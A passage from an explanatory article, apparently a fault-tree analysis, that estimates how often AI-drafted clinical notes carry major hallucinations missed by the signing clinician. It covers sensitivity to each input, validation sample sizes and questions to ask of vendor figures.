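The clinicians in the *CARE* trial knew that their task was to look for errors, but in ordinary practice some doctors may sign a note without reading it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. Some of those notes presumably needed no changes, so 14.9% is an upper limit on the share that nobody read. If nobody had read any of the unedited notes, V would have a probability of 0.149 + 0.851 × 0.53 = 0.60, and the answer would rise to 10.3%.

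### Where the inputs do not fit the tree

The 9.1% joins two measurements that researchers made for other purposes:

| The tree needs | The studies provide | Likely effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One product in its current version | An average of 18 experiments, built around a 2023 version of GPT-4 | Too high for a well-designed tool |
| Consultations with real patients | Mock consultations with actors | Unknown |
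| The same model for both inputs | Notes by GPT-4 for H, summaries by Llama-3.3-70B for V | Unknown |
| Major hallucinations that clinicians miss | All hallucinated sentences that clinicians miss, as labelled by GPT-5 | Too high if clinicians notice serious errors more easily |
| Doctors checking notes about their own patients | Clinicians checking strangers' records against the source | Unclear, since doctors know their patients but rarely have a transcript |

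Changing the model and the labeller can change the answer a lot. In the *CARE* data, GPT-5 labelled 4.4% of the sentences in Llama's summaries of doctor–patient conversations as hallucinated, three times the 1.47% that doctors found in the GPT-4 notes. If 44% of these hallucinations were major, as in the GPT-4 notes, P(H) would be 43% and the answer would be 23%.

Physicians in the California pilot judged whole notes from their own visits, so their results can be used to check the fault tree's answer without converting from sentences to notes. They reported a hallucination in 41 of 356 drafts (11.5%). In nine drafts (2.5%), they rated the hallucination's potential for harm at 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

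That 2.5% includes only hallucinations the physicians noticed, so multiplying it by the clinicians' miss rate would be a mistake. If they noticed 47% of the serious ones, they missed 53 for every 47 they reported. The share of notes with a missed serious hallucination would then be 9/356 × 53/47 = 0.029, or 2.9%.

That is about a third of the tree's answer, but the gap depends on the severity level at which an error counts as serious. Errors at level 3 included a false statement that a patient was on methadone, which could easily change treatment. Including level 3 brings the count to 23 drafts and the estimate to 7.3%, much closer to the tree's 9.1%. This suggests that 17.1% is not an absurd value for H, but it doesn't confirm the tree, because both calculations use the same 47%.

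### Which input moves the answer most

Halving either input to an AND gate halves the result. The inputs differ only in how wrong each could be. The table changes one thing at a time and leaves the rest at 17.1% and 53%:

| What changes | Lowest | Highest | Signed notes with a major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up of the tool | 1 major hallucination in 25 notes (Experiment 8) | 25 in 25 notes (Experiment 5) | 2.1% to 34% |
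| Clinician's miss rate | 12% (speech-recognition notes) | 80% (weakest of the three *CARE* clinicians, on omissions) | 2.1% to 14% |
| Clustering | 3 errors per affected note | 1 error per affected note | 3.3% to 9.9% |

The set-up matters most, with a sixteen-fold range, so a clinic should measure its own tool's error rate before it refines the estimate of its doctors' miss rate. The 34% comes from Experiment 5, whose method Asgari and colleagues discarded because it made so many errors. It is better read as a warning about untested changes than as a likely rate for a product on sale. If the 34% is excluded, the clinician's miss rate might matter just as much as the set-up.

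Changing one input at a time also understates the uncertainty. Changing the set-up and the reviewers together would give results from 0.5% (the best set-up with the most careful reviewers) to 51% (the worst set-up with the least careful reviewer).

Even a clinic that used exactly the set-up of Experiment 8 would not know its risk. One affected note out of 25 is consistent with a true rate anywhere between 0.1% and 20%. With a miss rate of 53%, the fault tree's answer could be anywhere from one signed note in 2,000 to one in nine.

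The standard for counting an error can matter as much as any of these inputs. Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of their notes again with the same model and evidence, but replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one. The share of candidate errors that the model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had a verified failure.

Neither standard is entirely correct. A physician who co-authored the study reviewed a sample without knowing the panel's rulings, and upheld 20 of 21 findings that had passed the strict review but also judged all nine rejected candidates to be genuine failures. The strict count therefore contains few false alarms but leaves out some real errors. An analyst who takes H from one study and V from another should check that both studies counted the same things as errors.

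### How many notes a claim needs

A hospital could easily test the tree's answer by comparing 100 signed notes with recordings of the visits. If 9.1% of signed notes contained a major hallucination, it should find about nine such notes. If it found none, its rate would probably be below 3%, and the tree's answer would be wrong for that hospital.

The 3% comes from a general rule. If each note fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n notes pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small p, this limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

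A single failure makes the test considerably longer. These are the approximate numbers of notes needed to support a claim at 95% confidence:

| Claim: no more than | No failures found | One failure found | Two failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of notes | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| 1% of notes | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Bedi and colleagues face the same limit when they tune their software. They want 95% confidence that it leaves no more than 15% of omissions unmarked on average. Even with a perfect result, they need at least 19 documents, since 0.85^18 is 0.054 and 0.85^19 is 0.046.

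The rule assumes that the checkers find every failure. If they find only 47% of major hallucinations, supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 64,000 notes without a detected failure, not 30,000. The notes must also come from different consultations.

Checking that many notes is hard even in a large health system. The California physicians produced 7,545 notes with the scribe in two months, so they would produce 30,000 in about eight months. But they assessed only 356 of those notes, and at that pace checking 30,000 would take about 14 years. A supplier who claims a rate of 1 in 10,000 should be able to say who checked the notes.

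### Questions to ask of a published figure

TORTUS, the company behind the study of 450 notes, summarises the results for NHS managers in a few lines. The summary gives a hallucination rate of 1.5%, a 75% reduction in major hallucinations and no major omissions in the best set-up. All three figures match the paper, but a buyer would need to ask five questions before using them:

1. What is the unit of exposure? The 1.5% is per sentence, not per note.
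2. Where did the number come from? The summary mentions 450 simulated consultations, but the 450 notes came from far fewer. The 75% reduction is a fall from four errors to one, which could be chance.
3. Which failures does the calculation treat as independent? TORTUS runs an automatic safety check on every note. To include that check in a fault tree, an analyst would need to know how often it misses the same errors as the clinician.
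4. Which version of the model does the figure describe? The paper names a 2023 version of GPT-4, but the summary names no model. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so they could only date the notes.
5. Has anyone compared the predicted harm with what happened to patients?

None of the studies behind this tree followed patients to see whether an error in a signed note led to the wrong treatment. Asgari and colleagues asked doctors which errors could change a patient's care, and Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to rate potential harm. Fox and colleagues graded severity against a written rubric and used no real patients. Bedi and colleagues measured what reviewers found and edited.

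That comparison requires two more events after the top event. Somebody must act on the false sentence, and the patient must be harmed as a result. Suppose the probabilities of these events are 5% and 10%, both invented. The chance of harm per note is then 0.091 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00046, or between three and four patients in the 7,545 notes of the California pilot. A hospital could look for such cases by checking a sample of signed notes against recordings, then following the affected patients' records for changes in treatment. Incident reports alone would not be enough, because doctors can't report false sentences they never notice.
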